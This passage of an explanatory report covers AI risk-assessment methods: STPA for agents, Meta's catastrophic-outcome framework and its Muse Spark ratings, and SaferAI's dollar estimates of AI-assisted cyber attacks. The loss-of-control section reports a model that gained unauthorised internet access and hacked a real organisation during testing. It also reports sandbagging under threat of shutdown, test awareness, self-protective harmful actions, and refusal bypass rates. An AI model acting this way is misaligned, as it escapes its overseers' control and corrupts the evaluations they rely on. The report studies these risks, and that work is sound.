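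In one example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then e-mails the colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment, although nobody attacked the system and each tool worked as intended.

Doshi and colleagues ask what each stakeholder values and turn that into a loss.

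| | User | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Hearing about changes in time |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | E-mails contain only essential details of the event, with no private reasons unless the user agrees | The agent promptly tells everyone else about the change |
| Rule that software can check | An e-mail must leave out anything that is private to the person receiving it | After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one e-mail to every attendee |

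The last row goes further than PHASE. A language model might not follow a written requirement, so Doshi and colleagues want separate software to check every tool call before it takes effect. The software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and ask the user about the rest. To do this, the software would need labels showing which data are private, which current tools don't reliably provide.

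The two stakeholders' interests can conflict. One strict option in the paper is to block all e-mails once the agent has listed the user's events. This would protect the user's privacy, but an agent that has to list events to find a scheduling conflict could then never e-mail anyone about the solution. Even the more precise privacy rule treats information derived from private data as private. The new meeting time depends on when the appointment is, so on a strict reading, the agent would need the user's permission to tell colleagues that the meeting is now at 3 p.m.

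Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model using Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of events up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data leaked. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is strong evidence about the modelled agent, but the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real one. The check also covers only the losses that someone thought to name. The researchers limit their approach to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

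*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to a broader agent, a company's AI model that writes code and runs commands. Both the model and the engineer who supervises it are controllers. The engineer can shut the model down, and the unsafe actions include failing to do so when the model has stopped responding, doing so only after it has refused several commands, and doing so when it is working normally. An analyst thinking only about a runaway AI might leave out the last of these, but it could cause losses for people who depend on the model's work.

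Language models can also help carry out the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examines a system whose language models call other software, and reports that language models were effective at working through the checklist of unsafe control actions. This could save a lot of time, but it adds another AI system that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards include e-mailing a report before anyone has resolved its errors, and using a description of the target system that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

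## Meta's framework for catastrophic outcomes

Doshi and colleagues could limit their method to agents with a narrow task. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this, because people will use the model for purposes nobody has listed. Meta therefore starts from a short list of catastrophes and tests whether a new model would help cause any of them.

Meta published the first version of its method, the Frontier AI Framework, on February 3, 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control over AI. It is dated April 7, 2026, in its change log, and Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

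### From a catastrophe to a decision

Meta's term for an unacceptable outcome is a "catastrophic outcome". The assessment works down from there:

1. Meta names the outcomes it wants to prevent. There are eight: three in cybersecurity, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control.
2. For each outcome, its staff and outside experts describe threat scenarios, which are causal routes that could be enough to bring the outcome about. The framework has twelve.
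3. They work out the enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need in order to play its part in a scenario. They also consider propensities, meaning what the model tends to do.
4. Meta tests the model for these, usually without safeguards and with the extra tools that users could give it. The aim is to find the upper limit of the risk.
5. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign one of three ratings.
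6. If the rating is high or critical, Meta adds safeguards, tests them and rates the remaining risk before it decides whether to deploy the model.

| Rating | When it applies | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy the model |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
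| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and nothing can mitigate the risk | The same condition on deployment, and develop further only if the risk is acceptable |

One scenario is enough to put a model in the high category, much as one easy branch is enough to satisfy an OR node. But outsiders can't draw the corresponding tree, because Meta does not publish the detailed steps of its scenarios.

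Meta also chooses a reference class for each new model, which is a group of its own and other companies' models with similar expected capabilities, uses, computing needs and release plans. Meta tests these models too, tracks whether the new model performs better than expected, and may run further tests if it does. The class helps Meta anticipate risks, although similarity on these points doesn't necessarily make two deployments comparable.

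### Following scaled fraud through the steps

One of the cybersecurity outcomes is fraud on a very large scale.

| Step | Scaled fraud |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from long-running fraud, extortion and scams |
| Threat scenario | Criminals automate much of a scam, from choosing victims to moving the money, and run it on a far larger scale for much less time or money than they could without frontier AI |
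| Enabling capabilities | Managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts; moving money between accounts while avoiding controls |
| Evaluation | Experts identify what limits today's scams, and Meta tests whether the model could remove those limits |
| Rating | High if the model could substantially contribute |
| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and restrictions on use |

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, covers the model behind the company's assistant, Meta AI. For the fraud scenario, Meta hired Charlemagne Labs to analyse the costs and workings of scams. The firm found that criminals had most to gain from using AI for tasks other than talking to victims, such as automated hacking and gathering information about targets.

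The dedicated fraud test, however, measures how convincing a model is in conversation. In each of 852 scenarios, Muse Spark plays a scammer and another model plays a victim secretly instructed to be sceptical. They exchange up to five turns, and a third model judges how believable and consistent the scammer is and how long it stays plausible. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, while four open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 41.2 and 54.0. Meta concluded that such a small lead would not produce the jump in scale that the outcome requires, so it did not rate the model high risk.

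The test is only weakly connected to the fraud scenario, because it covers neither of the framework's example capabilities, managing accounts and moving money. Meta acknowledges that conversation isn't the most direct limit on fraud and treats its hacking tests and general tests of computer use as partial substitutes. Five turns of conversation also seem too few for the scams in this scenario, in which a criminal may spend weeks gaining a victim's trust.

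Meta added safeguards anyway. The model alone complied with 68.8% of requests to act as a scammer, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% for the complete Meta AI product.

In Meta's next report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, the newer model scores only 5.1 on Charlemagne Labs' test, down from 57.3 for the earlier model. Scores are comparable only if the maximum number of turns is the same, and Meta's description of the newer test doesn't give that number. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the newer model is worse at lying, and it's hard to tell whether the risk has changed.

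Meta also doesn't say how much money counts as "significant financial loss", which is at the top of the chain. Numerical estimates of misuse damage are attempts to fill this gap.

### What the four criteria leave out

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. In the table below, only the nuclear example comes from Meta.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a harm left out |
|---|---|---|
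| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal route to the outcome and simulate a scenario along it | Nuclear attack, for now, because suitable tests are at an early stage |
| Catastrophic | The effects are devastating, large in scale and potentially irreversible | A wrong drug recommendation that kills one patient |
| Net new | Without general-purpose AI, the outcome could not happen at that scale, at that cost or through that kind of attacker | Scams of the size and cost that criminals already manage |
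| Instantaneous or irremediable | The effects are immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Hiring software that disadvantages one group for years until a court intervenes |

Meta accepts that harms outside the criteria can be serious, and assigns those that are gradual or can be partly remedied to its other safety processes. This keeps the framework short enough for executives to use in release decisions. But most of the harms in the hospital, sepsis and calendar cases would fall outside it, even if they affected many people one at a time.

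The criteria are also less strict than they look. Scaled fraud fits the fourth criterion poorly, because losses build up victim by victim and banks can sometimes recover the money. The third criterion allows an old crime to count as new if AI makes it much cheaper to commit.

The plausibility criterion causes a different problem, because it makes the choice of outcomes depend partly on what Meta can test. Meta has written a sample outcome in which someone uses machines such as drone swarms to kill people or destroy infrastructure. It considers this potentially catastrophic but hasn't made it one of the eight outcomes, because the methods for evaluating it are too immature. This reverses the usual order of a goal-driven assessment, since a terrible outcome can be left off the list for lack of a good test.

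### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta already organised the first version of its framework around catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios. According to the later change log, the main standard for a high or critical rating was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. In version 2, Meta replaced this with "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor.

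Stein-Perlman (2025), in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticised the first version of the framework for the word "uniquely", very high cybersecurity thresholds and thin safeguards. The problem with "uniquely" is that if two companies each release a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, neither model is unique, because the novice could use the other one. Both companies could then rate their models below the threshold, even though the public faces a new danger.

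The old wording has some merit, because withholding a dangerous model may do little good if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. But a company that reasons this way lets its least careful competitor decide which models are acceptable to release.

Meta also lowered the cybersecurity thresholds. The first version's example was an automated attack on a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as fully patched software and multi-factor authentication. In version 2, the network need only have protection typical of its kind. A model that could break into ordinary hospitals but not the best-defended banks could therefore meet the new threshold.

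The consequences of a high or critical rating became milder at the same time. Meta changed its label for the action at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". So a model can reach a threshold more easily, but Meta can proceed at every level if validated safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Half of the critical threshold still uses the phrase "uniquely enable," applying it to models whose risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment. If such a model would only make a substantial contribution when deployed, it is rated high. Meta can't deploy the model under either rating, but only the critical rating restricts further development, so the old wording can still determine whether Meta keeps working on it.

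In practice, Meta also still compares its models with rival models. The fraud scenario compares criminals' costs with what they would be without any frontier AI, but when Meta applied the scenario to Muse Spark, it relied on the model's "marginal increase" over other AI models. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, Meta could clear every one of them this way while fraud becomes much cheaper overall.

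### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta rated both models in all three areas.

| Area | Muse Spark before safeguards | Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards | Both after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | High | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

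"High" here means Meta could not rule it out. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives a related model the same ratings as Muse Spark.

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta considered three outcomes:

- people with low or moderate skill obtain medium-impact weapons;
- highly skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones;
- highly skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

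Meta first tested Muse Spark's scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and the model did better than human experts on several tests. Such knowledge has many legitimate uses, so a good score is weak evidence of danger. Meta and the consultancy Faculty therefore wrote 44 tasks about the obstacles that usually stop attackers. A version of Muse Spark with most of its safety training removed earned at least half the available points on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about carrying out an attack. Meta labelled these answers at least "possibly enabling".

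The best open-weight model in the comparison reached the same level on 8, 9 and 12 tasks. Under the first version's wording, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark did not uniquely enable anything. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, so the new wording made a practical difference here.

In cybersecurity, Meta begins with simple hacking exercises. If a model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, given ten attempts at each, its risk rating stays at moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 79.0% of one standard set, so Meta gave it harder tests, where it completed none of ten simulated attacks across several computers. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97.0% of the same set and completed one of the ten attacks, once in 20 attempts. It also got further than Muse Spark in several others, so Meta could no longer rule out a high rating.

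The lower ratings after safeguards depend partly on refusals. Meta AI refused 98.0% of harmful requests on a biosecurity test, and between 92.6% and 99.2% when Meta applied five standard methods for getting around refusals. The framework's example minimums are lower, at 80% without such methods and 40% with them, so a product could give unsafe answers to more than half of the requests that use these methods and still meet the minimum.

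These were fixed attacks, though. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got generally disallowed content from Muse Spark in 44.6% of attempts. Those attempts covered other subjects, and the model did not have the product's additional defences, but the result still suggests that fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is.

Meta withheld a good deal of the evidence:

- It doesn't describe all its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, because disclosure could weaken them. It publishes refusal rates but no comparable results for the systems that deter repeated misuse and monitor users over time.
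- It doesn't name the open-weight models in the tests of attackers' obstacles.
- It left out results on "critical failures", mistakes that would make an answer useless to an attacker, because its experts disagreed about how to define them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of defences would help an attacker. But it makes the rating after safeguards, which the release depends on, much harder for outsiders to check than the rating before them.

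Meta also postponed a full assessment of new biological weapons. It thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks in that area, but considered the other two outcomes more relevant to a chat product without an application programming interface (API) for outside developers to build on. Muse Spark 1.1 does have an API. Meta again rated the other two outcomes high, but gave no separate rating for new biological weapons.

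### Loss of control without a list of harms

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Because many of the disasters that could follow may not be foreseeable, Meta looks for control mechanisms whose failure is common to many routes to disaster, and treats those failures as the outcomes instead of trying to list the disasters.

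| Outcome | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of the ability to evaluate an AI before deployment | AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than people can test them; behaviour in tests stops predicting behaviour in use |
| Loss of the ability to monitor an AI in operation | The AI disables or corrupts the monitors; the AI adapts its behaviour to evade them |

In STPA, these would be hazards rather than losses. Meta assumes that if people lost control of an AI, it would eventually stop performing as intended and a catastrophe would follow, so Meta never has to specify who would be hurt or how.

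This shows a limit of working back from harm. The method works for scaled fraud because people already know what fraud is and how criminals commit it. If nobody can describe the final harm, the analyst has to start with the existing controls and ask how each could fail. That is close to a component-based assessment, with evaluation and monitoring as the components.

With this approach, a safeguard on a shared control can help against disasters nobody has imagined. But the approach can't rank failures by how much damage they would do, and it covers only the controls on the list. Meta names two more possible failures but considers them too poorly understood to include yet. In one, people gradually become unable to oversee AI, perhaps because they lose the necessary skills. In the other, an AI escapes containment, for example by copying itself elsewhere.

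On August 5, 2026, less than four weeks after publishing the "moderate or lower" rating for Muse Spark 1.1, Meta disclosed that the model had gained unauthorised internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked a real organisation. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta two days later to question its containment, its detection of unusual activity and its decisions to reduce safeguards during tests. The incident doesn't prove the rating wrong, since Meta's definition requires that people cannot regain control. But Meta had left containment, the control that failed, out of its rated outcomes.

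The tests for the included scenarios can also give unreliable results. Meta put Muse Spark under pressure by telling it, for example, that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much biological expertise. Meta did not tell the model to do badly, but its scores fell significantly on two of six sets of questions, and by about 4% on average across all six. Meta called this emerging evidence of strategic behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. In a follow-up, Meta found that this had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

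Meta judged these effects too small to change the rating. It also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests can't rule this out. Meta therefore has to rely largely on behavioural tests to assess a scenario in which those tests no longer predict behaviour.

The framework's example limits are lenient here as well. For a test in simulated workplaces where a model could take harmful actions to protect itself or its goals, the example limit is 50%. Muse Spark took such actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The rate for Muse Spark 1.1 was 1.1%.

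### Outcome thresholds and capability thresholds

Many developers set capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified thing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Meta argues that outcomes are a better basis for thresholds than capabilities because they change more slowly. A developer may have to rewrite a list of dangerous skills when models learn to use new tools, but mass poisoning remains an unacceptable outcome. An outcome threshold also makes the developer consider the other steps needed to cause harm. For example, Meta sees access to materials as the main obstacle to a nuclear attack, so a threshold based on nuclear knowledge alone could lead to expensive safeguards that prevent little harm.

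Capability thresholds have the advantage of requiring fewer predictions about the world. A developer can test whether a model finds serious flaws in software without first estimating how criminals, banks and police will respond. The threshold also covers uses that nobody listed, since a model that is good at finding such flaws could help with extortion, spying or sabotage. But the tests become less useful as models improve. On the standard set of hacking exercises, the share that Meta's model solved on its first attempt rose from 65.4% in the April report to 92.9% in the July one.

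In practice, the two kinds of threshold overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that developers' published biosafety thresholds were mostly slight variations on one idea: whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with other available resources. That idea combines a capability, a type of attacker and a harmful outcome.

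Meta's own approach is also a mixture. In the Muse Spark 1.1 report, Meta says it defines the "high risk" threshold "in terms of model capabilities", but the outcomes determine which capabilities it tests. The test results then largely determine the rating. Neither step requires estimating how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost, so a model that could add a few large frauds a year and one that could add thousands might both be rated high.

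## Estimating the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyber attacks

To tell a small increase in damage from a large one, an assessor needs numbers for attackers, attempts and losses. Researchers at the research organisation SaferAI and their partners have tried to supply these for cyber attacks by building nine risk models. Each model estimates how much one kind of attack costs its victims in a year and how AI changes that cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the results. It calls an unacceptable outcome "harm" and measures it in US dollars.

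### Splitting the damage into factors

Each risk model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the general approach, which treats risk as frequency × probability × harm. Splitting frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes shows whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to attack more often.

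To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, the counterpart of ATLAS for conventional computer systems, which lists 14 aims an attacker may have. The researchers keep a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack. A longer attack is therefore less likely to succeed, which isn't the case under the lowest-score rule in the hospital's attack trees. If an attacker can try two independent methods, A and B, and either would complete a stage, the chance of completing it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

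The researchers decided against full attack trees because each tree describes one particular network, and they wanted results for thousands of companies. Experts also could not have estimated every branch.

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year. An attempt has three stages, with success chances of 50%, 25% and 40%, so one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each success costs the victim $1 million, so the damage totals $50 million a year. Then the groups get an AI system that doubles their chance at the second stage and helps a little with everything else.

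| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 19% |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 2 | 58% |
| Damage per success | $1.0m | $1.1m | 1.1 | 8% |
| Yearly damage | $50m | $165m | 3.3 | 100% |

The chance of success accounts for most of the increase (58%). Because the factors multiply, logarithms give each factor's share (for success, log 2 ÷ log 3.3), which is also how SaferAI divides up the increase. The smaller changes still matter, because measuring only the chance of success would give an estimate of $100 million instead of $165 million.

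### The nine scenarios

The researchers described each attack by its attacker, target and method, and picked nine combinations of these with the help of four cybersecurity experts.

| Attacker | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small or medium-sized business | Payments sent to the wrong account |
| One to three people | Organisation with sensitive data | Extortion over stolen data |
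| One to three people | Small or medium-sized business | Stolen logins, sold to other criminals |
| Professional group of about ten | Bank, shop or telecoms company | Service goes down |
| Professional group of about ten | Small or medium-sized business | Ransom and recovery costs |
| Professional group of about ten | Large company | Ransom and recovery costs |
| Leading state-level team | Regional power company | Local power cuts |
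| Leading state-level team | Major power company | Power cuts across several regions |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons manufacturer | Stolen designs |

Like Meta's threat scenarios, each of these describes a route to harm, but with a number for every part. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common and left out any for which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Leaving those out saves effort, but it also means that a finding such as "AI raises the damage in most scenarios" partly reflects how they chose the scenarios.

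### A baseline without AI

The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. The paper gives one of these baselines in full, for ransom attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per success, averaged over all victims | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
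| Recovery cost per success | $0.3m | $0.65m | $1.5m |

Nine of the attack's stages can fail. Their most likely success rates range from 50% to 90%, and multiplying them gives an overall success rate of 6.4%. With rounded figures, the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m, or about $102 million a year.

There is almost no public data on failed attacks, so many of these figures rest on chains of assumptions. To count the groups, the researchers started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who work with the big ransom operations. They assumed a third were groups of about ten people and rounded the result to 200 groups. They then kept the 40% that target companies of this size, the 40% of those that use this form of extortion, and the 29% of those that get in by the route in the scenario, which left about ten groups.

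The estimated number of attempts can change tenfold depending on how the data are read. Some records suggest three to six victims a year per affiliate. The paper elsewhere defines an affiliate in this scenario as a whole group, but here it treats the records as counts per person and multiplies by ten to get a group total. Court records on two individuals fit the per-person reading. With an assumed success rate of about 10%, that reading gives 350 attempts a year, while counts per group would give about 35. The researchers settled on 200, mainly because they had estimated from working hours that a group could manage about 150. With 35 attempts, the baseline would be $18 million instead of $102 million.

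They also checked the result against outside figures. Scaled up to everyone in the trade, the baseline implies about $600 million in ransoms a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in this scenario, so the check is little evidence for the rest of the estimate.

### From benchmark scores to AI help

The researchers looked at more than 20 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and chose Cybench, a set of security exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it can do. For Cybench, they measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check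 part of the result.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent the researchers knew of in late 2025 had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113, then summed the ranks from 1 upward for as long as the total stayed below 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, they treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them, along with three much harder ones.

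Experts use their judgement to estimate the chance that a given kind of attacker would get through a given stage of an attack if they had an AI that could do every benchmark task up to a particular one. Each factor uses whichever benchmark fits it better, but sometimes neither fits well. For example, Cybench is the proxy for skill at ransom negotiation, partly because some of its tasks involve encryption, and many of the experts found it hard to generalise from Cybench tasks to negotiation.

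### Asking the experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on the small-company ransom scenario in two rounds. For each factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons online and estimated again. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert per round. It cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the project.

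The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers. Some thought AI would let new groups carry out attacks. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because the big ransom operations ask newcomers for a deposit and victims pay only criminals with a reputation. On the number of attempts, some expected automation to save attackers a lot of time, while others thought more attacks would attract too much police attention.

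Some experts also seemed unaware of how much their estimates differed from the others'. An expert might be expected to give a wider range when her guess is unusual. The researchers calculated the correlation between how unusual each expert's guesses were and how wide her ranges were, and got values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

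Having human experts estimate nine scenarios would have been too expensive, so the researchers tried using a language model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and had it estimate the factors in every scenario. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, perhaps because the same model played all five roles and their opinions were not independent. They sometimes estimated that an AI capable of harder tasks would help attackers less, although the researchers had told them that it could also do all the easier ones.

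These differences add up in the total damage, where the human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of how much AI helps, so the published increases may be systematically too low.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying nine or ten best guesses gives one number and hides how uncertain each guess was. The researchers instead use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

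1. They turn each expert's range into a probability distribution.
2. The computer picks one expert at random.
3. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them.
4. It repeats this, 100,000 times for the results below, and the spread of answers is the uncertainty in the total.

Taking all the values in a draw from one expert avoids pairing one person's pessimism about attackers with another's optimism about defences.

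These are the results for the small-company ransom scenario, using the simulated experts. The range in brackets runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Factor | AI of late 2025 | AI that can do nearly all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
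| Total yearly damage | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

In the first column, the top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. The chance of success changes most between the columns.

The $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million estimate for the AI of late 2025 is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so the small gap between them doesn't show that AI added nothing. Most draws include a low value for at least one stage, which pulls the whole product down, so the peak lies well below the average. Murray and colleagues therefore compare averages instead. By that measure, AI at the level of late 2025 raises the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most for the lone amateur. AI that could do nearly all the benchmark tasks would raise the estimates further.

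The factor that contributes most to the increase varies by scenario, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker. AI can also change the stages where attackers most often fail. In the human estimates for the ransom scenario, attackers without AI have more trouble getting wider permissions on a network than moving between its machines. With the AI of late 2025, they have more trouble moving between machines, which could affect where a company spends its security budget.

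The two scenarios in which damage falls, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, are partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution with this average:

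average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline estimate for a quantity ranges from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average drops to 10, and expected damage would fall by about a quarter even though the best guess is the same.

The human estimates have the opposite problem. Their average lies above the middle half of the simulated results because a few extreme draws account for much of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at judging extremes, and suggest that decision-makers might prefer to use the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

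### The case for dollars or deaths per year

Unlike a score from 1 to 5, an estimate in dollars or deaths has a unit, so people can compare it with other risks and with a limit. The companion methodology paper cites US aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For nuclear reactors, the US regulator's benchmark for core damage is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. SaferAI suggests that assessors could count casualties for biological and chemical weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) already uses a dollar limit. It tests which release conditions would keep the extra damage from a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview below $1 billion, a benchmark set in law.

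Estimating damage in dollars also makes it possible to put a value on safeguards. In the illustrative example, AI adds $115 million in damage a year. If safeguards kept three quarters of the AI's help from reaching criminals, that figure would fall to about $29 million, and a developer could compare the saving with what the safeguards cost. SaferAI's published models leave out the effect of safeguards and assume that attackers get full use of the AI, on the grounds that determined attackers can still get around most safeguards.

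Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than vague ones. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, something in the model needs correcting, but almost any result could be made to fit a prediction of a "significant" rise. SaferAI's favourite precedent is the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 estimate of the chance of nuclear accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and the US regulator partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had also found that minor faults contributed more to the risk than the large failures that worried regulators, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults.

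Reactor risk assessment is only a partial precedent for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can specify in advance how a reactor may fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI. The paper, written by a team that includes several SaferAI staff, draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no consensus on which methods count as the state of the art. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative, proposing similar networks of linked probabilities mainly to set thresholds.

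### Objections and replies

SaferAI accepts that its experts disagree widely and asks people not to base decisions on the exact figures. It argues that written estimates show where the disagreement lies. The number of attempts in the baseline supports this, since a reader can find the step that converts counts per affiliate into counts per person and work out how it affects the total, which a rating of "high" would not allow.

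Benchmarks are a harder problem because once an AI system can do the hardest task on the list, the method gives the same estimate for it and for every better system. AI systems may reach that point soon, given how quickly Meta's models improved at hacking exercises. SaferAI's researchers say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their current approach. They are adding realistic simulated networks, records of what AI systems do during tests, and reports of real incidents.

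Multiplying the factors can also give a misleading estimate when they affect each other. The researchers partly address this by asking for the chance that an attacker passes each stage, given that they passed the one before. They still treat the four main factors as independent and keep defences fixed. In the comments on SaferAI's account, a reader, Fabien, objected that attacks would become more common if they were very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences. The researchers agreed. They could model such links, but experts would have to estimate more numbers, and bad estimates might cancel out the benefit.

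Fabien would rather ask experts directly for the yearly damage, because they can then take such effects into account. He argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the two, which the organisers chose. SaferAI replied that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different attack, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which narrower questions led to better estimates, but it hasn't tested this for AI and hopes to try both methods together. It also hasn't yet compared its models with real losses, which would be the best way to settle the argument.

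For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, experts directly estimated the yearly damage from worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. Their median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. The sample was small and the uncertainty high. Even so, the figure is several times the top of SaferAI's range for the small-company ransom scenario, and none of SaferAI's nine scenarios involves a worm.

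The ransom baseline covers about ten criminal groups and well under a thousandth of the world's losses from cybercrime, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This gap is easy to miss when the total looks precise. Murray and colleagues reply that covering more of the losses would take many more risk models, and that they could link some of them, so that logins stolen in one scenario lead to a ransom attack in another, for example. But the baseline for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet has no attackers and no attempts, so the estimated damage is zero however much AI would help. Murray and colleagues accept that entirely new threats will need a different method.

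## Impact assessments under the European Union's AI Act

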